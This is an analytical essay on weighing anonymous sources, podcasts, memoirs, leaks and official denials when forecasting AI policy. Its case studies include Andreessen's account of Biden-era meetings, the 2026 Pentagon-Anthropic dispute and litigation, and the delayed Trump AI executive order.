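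Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* specifies that the sources should be independent, but a reporter can only establish this by asking each one how they know. A second source helps more if they come from a different part of the story, such as someone at the agency that would have to carry out the order. Reuters tells its reporters to talk to people on all sides of a negotiation, which may improve accuracy more than counting sources does.

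Stories repeated by other outlets need the same care. Associated Press reporters who want to use another outlet's anonymous story must first try to get the information on the record, or at least confirm it themselves, and must credit the first outlet for any anonymous material they take from it. So a reader who sees one story on five websites should look for the words "first reported by". An outlet that confirmed the story itself adds some evidence, though it may have relied on the same source.

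Under the ban on speculation, a careful editor would cut "The White House will probably sign the order" but count "The White House is considering an order" as information, although the second claim could be true if two aides had exchanged a draft. The Times's memo says that sources who insist on anonymity give up the chance to have their interpretation appear in the paper. This keeps out spin, but a forecaster reading the paper may never learn how likely the source thought the order was, whereas podcast guests offer their odds freely.

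### Podcasts

Hosts of podcasts about technology and politics often belong to the world they cover. *All-In*, one of the most popular, has four investors as hosts, and one of them, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In July 2025 the show co-hosted the Washington event at which Trump presented the AI Action Plan and signed three executive orders on AI. A host with those ties may know far more than a newspaper reporter, but has little reason to ask the people a friendly guest has criticised for their account. Podcast corrections are also hard to find. A newspaper can attach a correction to the article, but podcasters usually make theirs in a later episode that many of the original listeners won't hear.

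*Audible reckoning* (2023), a study by the Washington policy institute Brookings, measures how often political podcasts spread false claims. It covers 36,603 episodes of 79 American shows, chosen from two of Apple's top 100 lists and from the political shows Apple recommended alongside them. Software transcribed the episodes and flagged passages that resembled any of 17,061 fact-checks by PolitiFact and Snopes, or that contained any of 184 terms linked to election fraud or the pandemic. At least two people then read each flagged passage. An episode counted against a show if the host endorsed a false or unsubstantiated claim or let a guest make one unchallenged.

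By that standard, 1,863 episodes, about one in 20, contained at least one such claim. Fifty-six of the 79 shows had shared one, but ten shows with conservative-leaning hosts accounted for more than 60 percent of the total. Podcasters repeated 681 false statements by conservative public figures and 16 by liberal ones. The data included about four times as many fact-checked statements by conservatives as by liberals, but the gap was still about elevenfold after adjusting for that.

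The one-in-20 figure can't be read as an error rate for podcast guests, because an episode can contain hundreds of claims and the method could catch only those that a fact-checker had examined or that used one of the listed terms. Fact-checkers need a public record to check against, so the method would almost always have missed a false account of a private meeting. The researchers think their count is too low even for public matters.

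False claims on podcasts seem to be most common when they help the show's own side. Before the 2020 election, claims of electoral fraud appeared in 3 percent of episodes. Between election day and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, they appeared in more than 28 percent, mostly on conservative shows, whose candidate had lost. A later Brookings study, *Echoes across the airwaves*, searched 1,885 episodes about Ukraine for four Kremlin propaganda narratives and found that podcasters rarely endorsed them. The narratives that did spread did so mainly because they suited American culture-war arguments. A guest's story therefore deserves the most suspicion when the host would also gain from it. The same show may be reliable on subjects in which neither has a stake.

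### Memoirs

Book publishers in the United States rarely check facts the way a good magazine does. The contract usually makes the author promise that the book is accurate, and a lawyer reads the manuscript for passages that could lead to a lawsuit. The lawyer will question an insult to a living person but has no reason to question a story that flatters the author. A legal review would not have caught Robert Kennedy's exaggeration of his restraint during the Cuban missile crisis.

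Many former officials who held security clearances must submit their manuscripts to the government before publication, but the reviewers look for classified information and don't check whether the stories are true. The CIA's standard disclaimer for books by its former staff denies that the government has authenticated anything in them. In 2020 the Trump administration sued to stop *The Room Where It Happened*, by the former national security adviser John Bolton, saying it contained classified information, while Trump was calling the book lies. If a reviewer insists that a passage is classified, that is, if anything, a hint that it is true, but readers seldom learn which passages those were. Review can also make a memoir harder to check, because the dates and names that reviewers remove are often details that another witness could have confirmed.

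### *Careless People*

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on global policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. She wrote that Facebook spent years trying to get back into China, which had blocked it since 2009. By her account, the company developed censorship tools to do this and discussed giving the Chinese government access to users' data. She also accused senior executives of personal misconduct.

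She had a personal stake as a dismissed employee with a book to sell. She had also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay whistleblowers a share of any penalties. Meta had at least as much at stake. It was about to face an antitrust trial, and it earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, even though its services remained blocked there.

Meta said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and described the book as a mix of "out-of-date and previously reported claims" and false accusations about executives. This is a partial denial, because old claims can still be true.

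The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator found that Wynn-Williams had probably broken the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and ordered her to stop promoting the book. Her publisher, which had not signed the agreement, kept selling it. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true, though a Meta spokesman presented the ruling as proof that a "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. A non-disparagement clause forbids even accurate criticism, and Meta would have wanted to enforce it whether or not the book was true, so the order is almost no evidence about her claims. The penalties she risked are slightly better evidence, because people are less likely to invent stories that could ruin them. Louise Haigh, a British MP, told the House of Commons that September that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

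On 9 April 2025 she testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that Meta had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools, and that starting in 2015 it had briefed party officials on new technologies, including AI. She drew a "straight line" from those briefings to Chinese military models built on Llama, Meta's downloadable AI model. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality" and pointed out that it did not operate its services in China.

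The censorship claim has the best support. In November 2016 the New York Times reported, citing current and former employees, that Facebook had built software to keep posts out of people's feeds in particular countries, with China in mind. Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook at the time, so outsiders can't rule out that she or someone close to her was a source, which would make the report weaker corroboration. Internal documents that she gave to the Washington Post and to regulators also support her account of the negotiations with China. The documents date from the time of the events, but she chose which ones to hand over.

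Part of her testimony about Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident living in the United States, is public record. Facebook did take action against his account in 2017, but its motive remains in dispute. She said Chinese pressure was behind the action, while the company said he had broken its rules by posting other people's personal information.

Her word is still the main evidence for what Meta's staff told Chinese officials about AI in private. Zuckerberg had discussed AI publicly in Beijing in 2016, so it would not be surprising if it had also come up in private. Her claim of a "straight line" from those briefings is much weaker. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model, which Meta said it had not authorised. The models were available online by then, so those researchers could download one without a briefing from eight years earlier.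 As with Michael's declaration, the oath supports her report of the briefings more than her inference from them.

Even a reader who believed the whole account would have learned mainly about Facebook's conduct before 2018. That helps in judging Meta's next assurance about China, but it helps little in predicting whether Washington would restrict open models in 2025.

### How often do unnamed sources turn out right?

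Few researchers have measured the accuracy of news from unnamed sources, because it is often unclear whether a story came true. Takeover rumours, which usually come from unnamed people close to the talks, are easier to check because a bid either arrives or doesn't. Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura followed 501 merger rumours published in the press between 2000 and 2011 in *Rumor Has It* (2015). Thirty-three percent came true, meaning the company received a public bid within a year.

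Rumours were more likely to come true if the reporter was experienced and knew the industry, and less likely if the company was famous and appealed to many readers or if the article used vague words such as "maybe". Investors took too little notice of these signs. The target's share price rose about 4.3 percent on average on the day of the rumour, then lost about 1.4 percent over the next ten days.

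A rumour that proves right one time in three is better evidence than it sounds. If 4 percent of similar companies received a bid in any given year (an invented figure), a rumour that raised the chance to 33 percent would have a likelihood ratio of about 12. Even then, the company probably would not receive a bid.

The finding about famous companies probably carries over to AI policy, where the best-known laboratories attract readers even when a story is thin. The 33 percent figure is harder to transfer. A merger needs two boards to agree on a price, while a president can sign an order alone, so a leaked order ready for signature may well come true more often than a merger rumour. But officials sometimes leak a proposal to see who objects, or to kill it. For a story reporting only that officials are "considering" something, a third seems a generous starting estimate. The record of leaks about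 AI orders is a closer comparison but much shorter.

Ahern and Sosyura counted bids, and companies often hold real talks that come to nothing, so the study doesn't show that reporters were wrong two thirds of the time. An editor who had both companies' emails could have confirmed that they were negotiating, but not that they would agree on a price, because the boards didn't know that yet.

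## What did the record later show about two disputed accounts of AI policy meetings?

Accounts of AI policy meetings seldom get as clear a test as takeover rumours, which come true or fail within a year. Marc Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials in May 2024 has never had a clear test, but Emil Michael's account of the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic has had a much better one because the two sides went to court and many of their emails became public.

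### Andreessen's meetings at the White House

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI startups. By Andreessen's account, they met senior White House staff in May 2024. He described the meetings to Joe Rogan that November, three weeks after Trump won the election, and the blog Inside Analysis quoted the main passage. Andreessen said the officials had described plans for a few large companies to do AI under government control. He said they told him not to bother with startups, because "There's no way we're going to permit that to happen." "We" here means the government, and a listener can't tell whether Andreessen was quoting the officials or paraphrasing them.

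In December he told the story again on Bari Weiss's podcast, *Honestly*. He said the officials wanted AI to be a game of two or three big companies, which they would wrap in a "government cocoon". He said he was paraphrasing when he used that phrase, but gave no such warning about the rest. He said he had objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public. He used the word "literally" to introduce the officials' answer, which was that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics of AI "if we decide we need to".

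He gave a third version to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in January 2025. The physics remark was shorter and worded differently, and he added that the plan was for Biden's second term. So the wording he had called literal changed, though the substance stayed the same, which was also the pattern in John Dean's testimony.

The condition "if we decide we need to" matters more than the striking words around it. An official who says the government could classify some mathematics in an emergency is describing a power, not necessarily a plan to use it. Congress gave the government a similar power in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. An official could easily have mentioned that law in an argument about whether AI can be controlled. Andreessen seems to have understood the remark as a plan, and he may have been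 right, but his own quotation doesn't establish that.

### What supports the account and what counts against it

Horowitz is the only other person known to have attended who has publicly backed the story. In July 2024, when he and Andreessen endorsed Trump on their podcast, they said White House officials had told them they could classify any area of mathematics that was heading in a bad direction. That was two months after the meetings and four before the election, so Andreessen did not make up the physics exchange for Rogan. But Horowitz shares a firm, a podcast and a political cause with Andreessen, and the two had certainly discussed the meetings. His agreement, like that of the lobbyist's colleague, should therefore count for only a few percentage points.

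Both men had a lot to gain from the story. Licensing rules for AI would have hurt the companies they fund, and they were giving money to Trump's campaign. The story also gave them a principled reason for supporting him, a choice that many people in their industry disliked.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contradicted Andreessen on Weiss's podcast later that December. He said OpenAI had not been part of any such arrangement, and he doubted that the Biden administration was competent enough to run one. Altman is also an interested party. If the government had picked two or three favoured companies, OpenAI would almost certainly have been among them, and it would have had good reason to deny this to an audience that included the incoming administration. OpenAI would also have denied it if it were untrue, so his denial should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the arrangement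 existed.

In these interviews, Andreessen named none of the officials, which makes his account hard to rebut. If a former official says that nobody said such a thing in her meetings, he can answer that he was describing meetings with other officials.

The policy published at the time is evidence against a ban on startups. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It did not require a licence, and it directed agencies to promote competition and help small developers. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended against restricting models whose weights anyone can download, at least until there was better evidence of harm. The administration's last big AI rule, in January 2025, restricted exports of the most advanced closed models and exempted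 open ones.

This is evidence about intent and hardly bears on what somebody said in a meeting. An administration with a secret plan might well publish reassuring documents, but it would be less likely to do so than one without a plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such documents would appear 90 percent of the time without a plan and 50 percent of the time with one. Somebody who thought a plan 20 percent likely should lower that to about 12 percent after seeing the documents.

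In September 2024 Andreessen Horowitz joined a billion-dollar funding round for Safe Superintelligence, an AI startup only a few months old. That seems inconsistent with a belief that the government would soon forbid AI startups. The partners may have expected Trump to win, or thought this company would be one of the few the government favoured. But although Andreessen described the matter to Rogan as finished, they evidently did not treat it that way.

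Officials probably said that AI would be concentrated in a few large, closely supervised companies, and one official probably mentioned classified physics. It is much less likely that the administration had decided to outlaw startups. Two worried investors could have mistaken a gloomy prediction about the cost of training models for a threat.

### Why nobody can score the prediction

Andreessen's account includes a forecast that the government would limit AI to two or three companies. The forecast has no date and no rule for deciding what would count as control. He later described it as depending on a second Biden term. Biden withdrew from the race in July 2024 and Kamala Harris lost it in November, so a forecasting site would have had to cancel the question. Andreessen spoke to Rogan after the election, when the forecast could no longer be proved wrong.

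A forecaster in May 2024 could have asked something narrower, such as whether the administration would propose a rule requiring a licence to release an AI model before 20 January 2025. It proposed no such rule, so a forecaster who raised their estimate to 30 percent after hearing the investors' story that spring would have done worse than one who stayed at 3 percent. This doesn't refute Andreessen, since he can say the plan was for later.

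In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed Andreessen's account. Sacks was a private investor when the meetings took place, and he belongs to the administration that benefits from the story. His endorsement adds almost no evidence unless he can show something he learned in office. Visitor logs could confirm that the two investors entered the White House. Any notes or emails that Biden's staff kept about the meetings went to the National Archives, and the public can't request them under the Presidential Records Act until January 2030.

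### What Trump told the investors at dinner

In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz also described a dinner with Trump. Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was very scary but that the United States had to win because otherwise China would. Both men came away confident that Trump would not hold American AI companies back.

Part of this can be checked. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This fits the insiders' account, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so a forecaster who had read the platform and never heard of the dinner would have given repeal the same probability.

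The dinner would have helped more with a question the platform didn't answer, whether Trump would later impose limits of his own, but it proved a poor guide. Federal limits on models came in June 2026, the same month as a new executive order on AI. On 3 July, The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reported that Anthropic was close to a deal with the administration to restore access to a restricted model. Trump may have been sincere two years earlier, but models had become far more capable since then, and a remark about a politician's attitude goes out of date much faster than a remark about a signed document. A forecaster could have known that in 2024 and let the dinner influence forecasts for 2025 while giving it very little weight for 2026.

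### Two sides with a lot to lose

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic also began with people describing private meetings to friendly audiences. Michael had led the talks and written the memo against Anthropic, although department rules assign such risk assessments to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. The Next Web, citing the Guardian and ProPublica, noted that financial disclosures showed Michael had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. He was defending his own negotiation and memo, and a ban on Anthropic could have helped a company in his portfolio, though none of this makes him wrong.

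Anthropic had even more at stake. It told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A public fight over surveillance and weapons could also help it recruit researchers and win customers who disliked the administration, as Michael quickly pointed out.

By the end of February the two sides were openly hostile. On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed in using AI to defend democracies but would not accept the Pentagon's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex" on X and accused him of wanting to control the military personally. Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, but Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 that afternoon.

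On 5 March Michael gave his side in two long interviews. One was on *All-In*, where Jason Calacanis introduced him as an old friend from their days at Uber, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). Sacks, a regular host, was absent that day. The other was with Pirate Wires (2026), which covers technology and politics. Its article was sympathetic to Michael but put Anthropic's denials next to two of his most serious claims, so readers at least knew that those claims were disputed.

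Very little of the evidence was public then. The dates below come mostly from the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Date | What happened | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Meeting at which, Michael says, Anthropic's leaders spoke of calls in real time | 24 March, in his sworn declaration |
| 4 December to 4 March | Amodei and Michael exchange emails and draft contract terms | Mostly 30 June |
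| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth sets his deadline | The same day |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | Immediately |
| 2 March | Michael's memo on the risk from Anthropic | After Anthropic sued on 9 March |
| 4 March | Michael's email: "I think we are very close here" | By 23 March, in Anthropic's sworn declarations |

### Which of Michael's claims held up

Michael was right about the central disagreement. His memo complained that Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department beyond what the law requires, and Amodei's emails confirm this. According to The Next Web, Amodei told Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance, which was why Amodei was not satisfied with a promise to follow the law. Anthropic agreed that its limits went further than the law, but disagreed with Michael about whether they were reasonable.

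The emails also support Michael's claim that he had been direct about what he wanted. He wrote that Anthropic's guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He rejected any line between offensive and defensive weapons. He later took the same positions in public, and the Pentagon had been asking for "all lawful uses" since the autumn of 2025, so it did not invent its objections after the talks failed.

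Michael described the talks to Pirate Wires as "three months of knockdown, drag-out negotiations". The judge, Rita Lin, read the emails from those talks and called them staid and respectful. Both descriptions could be honest, because the emails leave out the meetings, where people are often ruder. Michael also said he found 25 pages of restrictions when he took over the portfolio in August 2025. That may be accurate too, but Anthropic eventually agreed to drop most of them, and only two remained in dispute. A listener who heard about the 25 pages would have thought the two sides were much further apart than they were.

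His most alarming claim held up worst. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied it could stop an operation by pulling its software or adding a guardrail. His memo had made a similar point about a company disabling its model during a war, and on 17 March he swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later, his second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Anthropic had sworn that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

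Anyone who knew how the Pentagon runs Claude could have checked this engineering claim. The department and its cloud providers test each version before using it, so the relevant experts worked on Michael's own side. A forecaster without access could still have asked one of the many engineers who have installed such a model on a customer's system whether its maker could turn it off from outside.

### The phone call and the Palantir question

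The story about phoning Anthropic during a missile attack has never been settled. In Pirate Wires, Michael said he had described a hypersonic barrage with 90 seconds to respond, and that Anthropic's team had replied that this might be an exception but "just call me every time something happens". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it. In his sworn declaration, he mentioned calls for permission but no missile.

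A claim with twenty witnesses should be easy to corroborate. Some of them presumably worked for the department, and its lawyers had a strong reason to collect a second sworn statement. Judge Lin's order cites only Michael on the point, which is mild evidence against his version, though the lawyers may have thought one witness was enough for their legal argument.

Heck swore that nobody had raised an "approval role" during the talks and that the idea first appeared in the government's court filings, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were “very close”* (2026). If somebody from Anthropic made the remark about calling, her statement could still be true, but the company's description, "patently false", was too strong.

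The other disputed conversation concerned the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said on *All-In* that Anthropic had afterwards asked Palantir, the defence contractor through which the military used Claude, whether Claude had been involved. He also told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been trying to get classified information. Anthropic said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

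Michael did not hear the original remark. By his account, an Anthropic executive spoke to a Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon, and Michael then told the public. His sworn declaration said only that an unnamed executive had questioned the use of the technology. Judge Lin noted that the record did not show whether the question was technical, legal or moral. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the department, before it designated the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use. So an exchange of some sort took place, but the only support for the threat Michael saw in it is the chain of people who passed it along.

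### Which of Anthropic's claims held up

Besides the threats, Heck recalled Hegseth praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the 24 February meeting and calling the company's concerns understandable. She said he never described the model as unsafe. The government did not dispute her account, although that last point badly damaged its case.

Anthropic's claim that it was not trying to run the military also held up fairly well. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it didn't like his terms, which someone seeking personal control over military operations would be unlikely to do.

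Amodei went further in a memo to his staff on 27 February, which The Information, a technology news site, later published. He wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their new deal was "just straight up lies", and that the administration disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. He apologised after the memo leaked. Judge Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but for criticising it in public, which is a different motive from failing to support Trump. She made no finding about whether OpenAI had lied.

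Neither side has proved who leaked the talks to the press. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was running an "info op", and his reason was that the leaks always concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons. But those were the two issues still in dispute, so any honest leak would have concerned them too. In the emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to public remarks by senior administration officials.

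### One week in March

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported just before 11 a.m. in Washington on 5 March that Amodei had resumed talks with the Pentagon and that a deal was possible. Amodei then wrote that the two sides had been having "productive conversations" over the previous several days. Michael replied on X that there was "no active" negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day.

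A reader that evening had to choose between two interested parties who seemed to contradict each other. Michael's email of 4 March, which surfaced later that month, showed that Amodei was right about the previous several days. Michael's claim was in the present tense, and it may also have been right about 5 March. The leak of Amodei's memo could plausibly explain the change, since the government's index dates the article to 4 March, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

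Michael's post was the better guide to what happened next. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the month ended without a contract. Suppose a forecaster on 4 March put the chance of a deal by the end of the month at 10 percent, and thought a negotiator was five times as likely to write "very close" if a deal was coming as if it wasn't. Reading the private email would have raised the forecast to 36 percent and worsened its Brier score from 0.01 to about 0.13. Michael's flat public statement would have lowered the forecast. His statement was credible because he was describing his own side's willingness to talk, and either side can end a negotiation alone. Anthropic's announcement that it would sue was credible for the same reason.

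The email was far more useful for predicting the court case. By 23 March the press had reported that the official who tried to sign a contract with Anthropic had called it an unacceptable threat two days earlier. A forecaster estimating whether a judge would block the ban should have raised the probability at once. Judge Lin blocked it on 26 March and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

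### Two courts and two answers

The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin's order of 26 March suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's public directive and the designation under one statute. It left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government had appealed her March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal while they waited for the other court.

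The other court was the federal appeals court in Washington, which reviews designations under a 2018 procurement law. On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend Anthropic's designation under that law while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. The Next Web's July article wrongly reported that an appeals court had reversed Judge Lin's injunction, which in fact stayed in force. A forecaster who relied on that report would have thought Anthropic had lost in both courts, a mistake that reading either docket would have prevented.

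On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Lin had called the record slim. The judges probably differed partly because they were applying different statutes. Hers concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington concerns sabotage by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company.

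The judges also disagreed about the motive. The April order traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the department's terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Lin traced it to the company's public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened in the same meeting to treat Anthropic both as essential to national defence and as a danger. She also noted that by April officials were discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

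Neither ruling settles who told the truth about the meetings. The judge who found retaliation did not find that Michael had invented the phone call, and the majority that accepted the department's fears did not find that Anthropic had demanded a veto. Even someone who knew every word spoken in the talks would have had trouble predicting the rulings, because they depended on the wording of two laws and on how much each judge deferred to the military.

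The public hearing was a much better guide to how the judges would vote. At the argument on 19 May, Katsas worried aloud that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported these remarks at the time, and four months later each judge voted as the remarks suggested. Anyone who read the article could have forecast the votes without a source inside the court, the company or the Pentagon.

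Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to grant Anthropic's pending rehearing request because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. To estimate the probability of a rehearing, a forecaster would also want to know how many such rulings the full court left in place over the same period.

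## How well have leaks, private assurances and official denials predicted AI policy decisions?

Most AI policy decisions have no public hearing like the one in the Anthropic case, where the appeals court judges showed how they would vote, so forecasters usually have only leaks, assurances and denials to work with. The table lists seven such statements from five cases and what happened after each.

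| Statement | Speaker's interest | What happened, and when | Document behind the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 May 2026: Trump will sign an order on frontier AI that week | Unnamed; both supporters and opponents had reasons to talk | He cancelled on 21 May and signed 12 days later | Invitations to a ceremony, but no public text |
| 22 May 2026: leaked draft of that order | Unknown | He signed it 11 days later with two changes of substance | Full text |
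| 9 April 2025: the White House has shelved controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | Unnamed | The government told Nvidia the opposite that day; the public learned six days later | None |
| 14 July 2025: the government will license H20 sales to China | Nvidia wanted the sales | Licences came within about four weeks, but few sales followed | Nvidia's own statement |
| 4 July 2025: no pause in the EU AI Act | The Commission wanted companies to keep preparing | It proposed a partial delay four and a half months later | The law as it then stood |
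| November 2025: leaked draft order on state AI laws | Unknown | Trump signed a softened version about three weeks later | Full text |
| November 2026: Trump and Xi agreed on humans in military AI decisions | The speaker serves in Trump's cabinet | No outcome yet | None |

### The order Trump didn't sign on the day

The White House began work on the AI executive order partly because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials disagreed in public about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

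Leaked accounts then agreed that the order would set up a voluntary review and that Trump would soon sign it. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 20 May that he would probably sign later that week. Early the next morning, *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) cited five people on the order's contents and three on its timing, and reported that he could sign it that same day. The White House had briefed the companies and invited their executives to a ceremony. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, while some guests were still travelling to Washington.

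The three sources who knew the planning were right about the plan, but they could confirm only that, because Trump had not yet made the final decision. More sources from the same planning meetings would have made forecasters more confident without giving them new information.

Suppose a forecaster that morning gave 90 percent each to a signing on 21 May and a signing by the end of June. The Brier score would be 0.81 for the first forecast and 0.01 for the second.

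The cancellation misled people in the other direction. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report, said the administration had no formal plan and no timeline for producing one. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* said it was unclear when or whether the government would act. Trump himself said "postponed", and he signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. A forecaster who cut the end-of-June estimate to 10 percent after the news would have scored 0.81 on that question too.

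### What the leaked draft got right

Politico published the seven-page draft order on 22 May, according to PPC Land (2026). Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reprinted it in full, and AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the signed text. Under both versions, developers of the most capable models could volunteer to give the government access before they released a model to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days for this and the signed order allowed 30, though some companies had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Almost everything else is the same, including whole paragraphs.

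Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, now works for the lobbying firm BGR. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Lobbyists have their own reasons for saying who won, but the two texts support his conclusion.

The draft also lets us check claims that insiders made afterwards. On the day of the signing, an unnamed source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured a shorter window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. A source also said that he and a White House economic official had pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing. The May draft already had all of this except the shorter window, and its licensing clause was identical.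 Sacks may have won those points earlier in the spring, but the cancellation seems to have gained him only a 60-day cut in a voluntary review, much less than the source's account suggested.

Leaked summaries were less exact than the leaked text. Mitchell's sources said the order would give the Office of the National Cyber Director 60 days to develop a framework. The draft did set a 60-day deadline, but it assigned the job to the Treasury and two security agencies and gave the National Cyber Director only a consulting role. Her sources may have been describing who would do the work in practice, since the Director's office hosted the companies when the framework was finished in August.

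### Who changed Trump's mind?

Trump told reporters he postponed signing the order because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and feared it would cost the United States its lead over China. Anonymous sources gave other explanations. Some of the four sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives couldn't attend the signing. Axios reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and Semafor reported that the three had persuaded the White House to call off the signing.

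Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, called that account false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards. These denials are about the timing of the calls, and both men apparently did talk to the president around then. The accounts would mostly fit together if Trump cancelled the ceremony after hearing from Sacks, spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, and only then decided that the draft could not go forward. Call records would probably resolve the dispute.

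Everybody in this dispute had a reason to slant the story. Meta and xAI would not want the blame for stopping a safety measure that many Republican voters favoured. A White House aide who had spent weeks on the draft might rather blame billionaires than admit that the president had never liked it. Sacks's role is the best-supported part of the story, because several outlets reported it and it fits Trump's public statements, though those outlets could have shared sources.

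The explanation mattered for forecasting the next step. If the problem had been the guest list, the same order should have come back quickly. If Trump had objected to the whole idea, it should have come back much weaker or not at all. The order returned in 12 days with a shorter window, which fits an objection to some of the terms better than it fits the other two explanations.

Officials had also relied on a private assurance. Sacks, who had left his government post in March, attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. By Wednesday night he was raising objections. An insider who told a reporter on Tuesday that Sacks didn't oppose the order would have been accurate, but that information would have been no use for predicting his position two days later.

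### What happened after the signing

Under a clause that looks reassuring to AI companies, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, read this as explicitly forbidding a licensing regime like the one for drugs.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department relied on export control law, which the order hadn't touched. The order's clause began with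 "Nothing in this section", so it only prevented people from reading a licensing power into that section and didn't limit the government's other powers.

The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

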